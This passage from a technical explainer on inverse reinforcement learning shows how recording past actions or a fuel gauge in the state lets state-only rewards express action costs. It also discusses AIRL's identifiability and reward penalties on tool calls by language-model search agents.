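0 + γ × r(s₀,a₀)/γ + γ² × r(s₁,a₁)/γ + … = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + …,

which is the original return. Dividing by γ cancels the extra discounting that the delay causes. If the task ends, the reward for the final state must still count, because it pays for the last action.

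The expert's behaviour also stays the same. The value of a new state x is R(x) + V(s), so the Q-value of an action is R(x) + r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s'), which is the old Q-value plus R(x). R(x) is the same for every action available in x, so the differences between Q-values don't change.

For the cart at γ = 0.9, the goal becomes two states. Arriving after gentle acceleration has a reward of −1/0.9 = −1.11, and arriving after hard acceleration has a reward of −4/0.9 = −4.44. Discounted by one step, these equal the original rewards of −1 and −4. The Q-values again differ by 3, so at λ = 1 the state-only reward predicts that the expert accelerates gently 95% of the time.

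Ma and Yu (2018), in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove a more general version in which the reward can be random and can depend on the next state. Their new state also records the reward the agent has just received. They wanted to preserve the spread of rewards, which averaging over next states removes. In their example, a shop with no stock orders two units for a total of 8 and sells each for 8. It sells none, one or two with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so its reward is −8, 0 or 8. The averaged reward is 0, which hides the risk from a cautious shopkeeper. The larger state keeps the three rewards separate.

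### What happens to the impossibility result

The earlier proof takes the state description as given, so this construction doesn't contradict it. On the original states, a perfect fit by a state-only reward is strong evidence that the expert doesn't care about actions in themselves. But with the full record, v(s',s,a) = λ log π(a|s)/γ gives a perfect fit for any expert whose choices depend only on the original state, so a perfect fit is no evidence about what the expert cares about.

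Recording the action in the state doesn't reduce the amount to learn. With 100 states and four actions, the original r(s,a) has 400 values, and the new reward has the same 400 values, each divided by γ. An observer also still needs to know the actions, so a GPS log that doesn't record the driver's use of the pedals isn't enough. The practical benefit is that an engineer can use software or formulas that accept only r(s).

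### Lighter records

Recording the previous state and action in the current state can greatly increase the number of states. With n states and k actions, there are up to n²k combinations of current state, previous state and previous action, plus n starting states. For 100 states and four actions, that is 40,100. If each action has only one possible outcome, the previous state and action determine the current state, and the total falls to 500.

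A designer who knows what the expert cares about can often record less. The simplest option is to record only the last action, which is enough for any cost that depends only on the action, including the cart's. It can miss costs that also depend on where the agent was. Suppose the bus manager can fit either a new engine or a second-hand one at any age. The workshop gives a part-exchange discount on new engines, so a new one costs 1 if the old engine is one month old and 5 if it is two months old. A second-hand engine always costs 3. The manager's preference for new over second-hand shifts by 4 between the two ages. But for each choice, the resulting engine age and last action are the same however old the replaced engine was, so a reward that depends only on these two predicts no shift.

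Recording the energy used in the last step solves a different problem. The energy can depend on both the state and the action, as it does for a motor when energy equals torque times speed. But this record can't distinguish two actions that use the same energy, such as the two motor commands above the current limit on the cable robot.

A fuel gauge records the total used so far. The state remains Markov, because the next total is the current total plus whatever this step uses, as the proof in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out for a running total of rewards. To charge a price p per litre, a state-only reward can subtract

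p × (1/γ − 1) × total litres used

at every step. At γ = 0.9, a litre burned now costs 0.111p at each later step. The discounted sum is 0.111p × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = p, which is the right price. If the task ends, the final state must charge p/γ for each litre on the gauge. For the cart, with effort in place of fuel and a price of 1 per unit, this gives −1.11 and −4.44 again.

The gauge also lets the reward express a budget, such as a large penalty once the total passes 10 litres, which isn't possible with a record of only the last step. But the reward still can't penalise the square of each step's fuel use. When the total goes from z to z', that square is (z' − z)², which contains the product z × z'. No sum of a term in z and a term in z' can reproduce that product.

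| Record | What a state-only reward can then express | What it can miss | States, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state and action | Any r(s,a) | Penalties on changes of action | Up to 40,100 |
| Last action | Any cost of the action alone | Costs that also depend on the previous state | 500 |
| Energy used in the last step, from 0 to 4 units | Any charge for that energy | Preferences between actions that use equal energy | 500 |
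| Total energy used over 50 such steps | A fixed price per unit, or a budget | Extra charges for using a lot at once | 20,100 |

For drivers who care about fuel, Cheng and colleagues suggest adding a gauge of total petrol consumed to the state. Their method for eliciting risk aversion assumes costs on states, so the gauge would let it include the petrol a manoeuvre uses. They also mention a buffer of past states and actions. Both are ideas for future work, and their existing proofs would not automatically cover them. Those proofs assume the observer can choose every transition probability, but no observer can design an environment in which the gauge rises without the driver burning petrol.

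An agent may also need a gauge after training. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) makes this point about agents that act on a running total of rewards, and notes that a learned model of the rewards could supply the total instead. A driver with a budget of 10 litres, for example, has to know how much fuel has been used. A trained agent could do without the gauge if fuel had a fixed price per litre, because the best choice wouldn't depend on past consumption.

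### Penalties on changing the action

Some designers penalise the change from one action to the next, rather than the state or the action itself. In *Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*, Xing, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a quadrotor drone to follow a path. Their cost gives the position error a weight of 1 and the change in the command a weight of 0.15. They use a similar penalty, with a weight of 0.1, for a simulated robot that pushes a box.

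If the state contains only the drone's position, orientation and velocity, even a state-action reward r(s,a) can't express this penalty, because it gives a command the same score whether the previous command was identical or very different. Once the state includes the last action, r(s,a) can penalize the difference between the two commands. For a state-only reward, the state must include the last two actions, because the reward can only score a change after it has happened. The easy fit described above also doesn't apply to an expert who dislikes changes, because this expert's choices depend on the last action as well as on the original state.

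The agent also has to observe its last action, because the best next command depends on it. Xing and colleagues add recent actions to the policy's observations to represent smoothness and delays in carrying out commands. Their box-pushing policy receives the last five actions. With 100 states and four possible actions, including the last five actions would give 100 × 4⁵ = 102,400 states. The robots' commands are continuous, so their designers give the past actions to a neural network as a few extra inputs instead of listing the states.

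Delays can make a reward depend only on the state without any redesign. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) describes the standard treatment of an agent whose actions take effect m steps late. The m pending actions are added to the state, and the reward depends on the environment's current state and the oldest pending action, so the action the agent is choosing now doesn't affect the current reward.

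### Whether AIRL's guarantee returns

Fu and colleagues' guarantee for AIRL requires that the true reward depend only on the state and that all states be linked through shared predecessors. The full record makes every r(s,a) state-only, so the guarantee might now cover experts with action costs, but only if the states that include the record are also linked in this way.

It doesn't, because the full record splits the states into separate groups, one for each original state that the agent can leave. From a state (s, p, b), where p is the previous state and b the previous action, the agent can reach only states whose recorded previous state is s. Two states with different recorded previous states therefore never share a predecessor, and no chain can connect them, because every link joins two states with the same recorded previous state. The starting states belong to none of these groups, since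 nothing leads to them.

An unlinked problem could still have a unique reward, so the argument needs one more step. Choose any number φ(s) for each original state, and add

γφ(s) − φ(p)

to the reward of the state (s, p, b). This is potential shaping in the larger problem, with a potential that depends only on the previous state in the record. Whatever the agent does next, the following record will name s, so the added term gives no action an advantage. The changed reward is still state-only and still fits the expert. One free value per original state therefore remains, exactly as with r(s,a). If actions have random outcomes, there is further freedom, because the reward can also vary between the outcomes of one action as long as its average stays the same.

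Under the full record, the three rewards compared earlier for the bus manager all become state-only, but they still lead to different predictions of what the manager will do after the switch to second-hand engines. Giving AIRL's state-only reward the full record is the same as giving AIRL a state-action reward one step late, so there is no reason to expect it to transfer better than a state-action reward.

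Recording only the last action can restore the links. Suppose the manager can keep an engine, fit a new one or fit a second-hand one, with no part-exchange discount. Whatever the current engine's age, the manager can reach "one month old, new engine just fitted" and "two months old, second-hand engine just fitted". Each state that follows keeping an engine shares a predecessor with these two, so all the states are linked. AIRL's guarantee then applies if training reaches its optimum. This assumes that the fee doesn't vary with the age of the old engine. If the workshop offers part exchange, this record can't express the reward.

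Many machines don't benefit in this way. For the joint that switches between two speeds, the current speed and last torque determine the previous speed, so the lighter record contains as much information as the full one and the states again fall into separate groups. The same is true of any system s' = As + Ba in which A is invertible, because one can solve for s given s' and a. A similar calculation should often work for nonlinear simulated robots such as HalfCheetah when contact with the ground doesn't interfere.

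A fuel gauge can also fail because some totals are not linked. If every step uses either 1 or 4 units, two different totals share a predecessor only if they differ by 3. Totals of 1, 4 and 7 are therefore linked, but 1 and 2 are not, much like the black and white squares in the chessboard example. Adding an option to wait, which uses no fuel, links all the totals.

### What the strange bus reward was measuring

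Delayed payment also explains the odd reward that fitted the original bus manager. With only two options, keep and replace, the engine's age reveals the last action, because a one-month-old engine has always just been installed and an older one has always just been kept. Charging the manager's own costs one month late gives −5/0.9 = −5.56 at one month, −0.44/0.9 = −0.49 at two months and −1.26/0.9 = −1.40 at three months. Adding 5.56 to each gives 0, 5.07 and 4.16, which is the state-only reward found earlier.

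That reward charged the replacement fee at the age that showed an engine had just been replaced, so it never really favoured worn engines. Once second-hand engines are available, it can charge the fee wrongly, because a two-month-old engine may have been either kept or just fitted.

Recording the last action distinguishes the two cases, but the original data contain no newly fitted engine that was already two months old. The data provide no evidence about the reward in that state, so the engineer has to assume, for instance, that the fee is the same as before. Even a unique reward covers only the states the observer has seen the expert face.

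### Text that contains its own history

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, every state contains all the earlier actions. A state-only reward can therefore count tokens, penalise repetition or subtract 0.001 for each token without a separate record of past actions.

The links between states disappear almost entirely, because two texts share a predecessor only if they are identical except for their last token. Potential shaping can therefore add an arbitrary value for every text that the model can continue, and AIRL's guarantee does not help.

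A reward that depends only on the world outside the text cannot reflect past actions that left that world unchanged. An AI agent might search the web, read pages and run code before it answers a question. Reading a page usually doesn't change it, so a run with 3 searches and a run with 15 can end with the same correct answer and the same outside world. Without discounting, a reward for correctness alone is the same for both runs. If one more search raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 60.1%, it also raises the expected reward, however much time or computing it takes.

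*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) reports that recent methods for training such agents typically reward correct answers and limit calls only with a cap. The agent then has no reason to make fewer calls than the cap allows, so some newer rewards penalise calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows some slack, so a task that needs four calls can use six without penalty. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalises searches beyond the fewest the model has used to answer the same question correctly.

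Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*, fix a budget for each task before training, using a successful run from existing data. For a correct answer with all the required evidence and no repeated calls, the reward at the middle price is

1 + 0.5 × tanh(1 − calls/budget).

With a budget of 3, the model earns 1.16 for two calls, 1.00 for three and 0.62 for six. With a budget of 10, it earns 1.19 for six. Repeated calls count twice against the budget, and missing evidence also counts against it. A wrong answer can earn partial credit for evidence, but always less than any correct answer.

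That last property is hard to guarantee with a simple penalty per call. If a correct answer earns 1 and each call subtracts 0.1, a correct answer after 15 calls scores −0.5, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong guess without any calls.

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. A tag in the prompt asks for low or high effort, and calls cost more under low effort. They tested the models on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require tools, with at most 20 calls per question:

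| Model size | Before this training | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 27.5% correct, 8.27 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

The medium-sized model made 59% fewer calls under low effort, with almost no loss of accuracy. More than half of this saving came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit, nearly all with wrong answers. But calls also fell by 57.5% on the 37 questions that the model got right in every run both before and after training, so the saving did not come only from abandoning hard questions.

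The gains in accuracy are weaker evidence for penalizing calls, because the comparison is with models that had not received this training. A version trained in the same way but without the penalty would show how much of the gain comes from the penalty.

However, a judge model judged that 21% of the calls low effort removed from the medium-sized model were necessary. That model's accuracy under low effort also fell from 75.8% to 63.2% on 2Wiki, a set of shorter questions with less waste to remove.

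A badly designed penalty for tool calls can stop an agent from using tools altogether. *Learning When Not to Act* warns that strong penalties early in training can have this effect. Ye and colleagues saw this when they trained the largest model with their own implementation of OTC-PO, a method that measures each run against the shortest correct run in the current batch. After 300 training steps, the model made about 0.01 calls per run. The two smaller models did not collapse under OTC-PO, and no model of any size collapsed under the new method.

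In all these methods, the designers choose the penalty for searching. Inferring it from an expert's transcripts would be harder than for the cart, because searching again and answering now never lead to the same text. An expert who stops after three searches may dislike searching again, or may expect a fourth search to find nothing useful.
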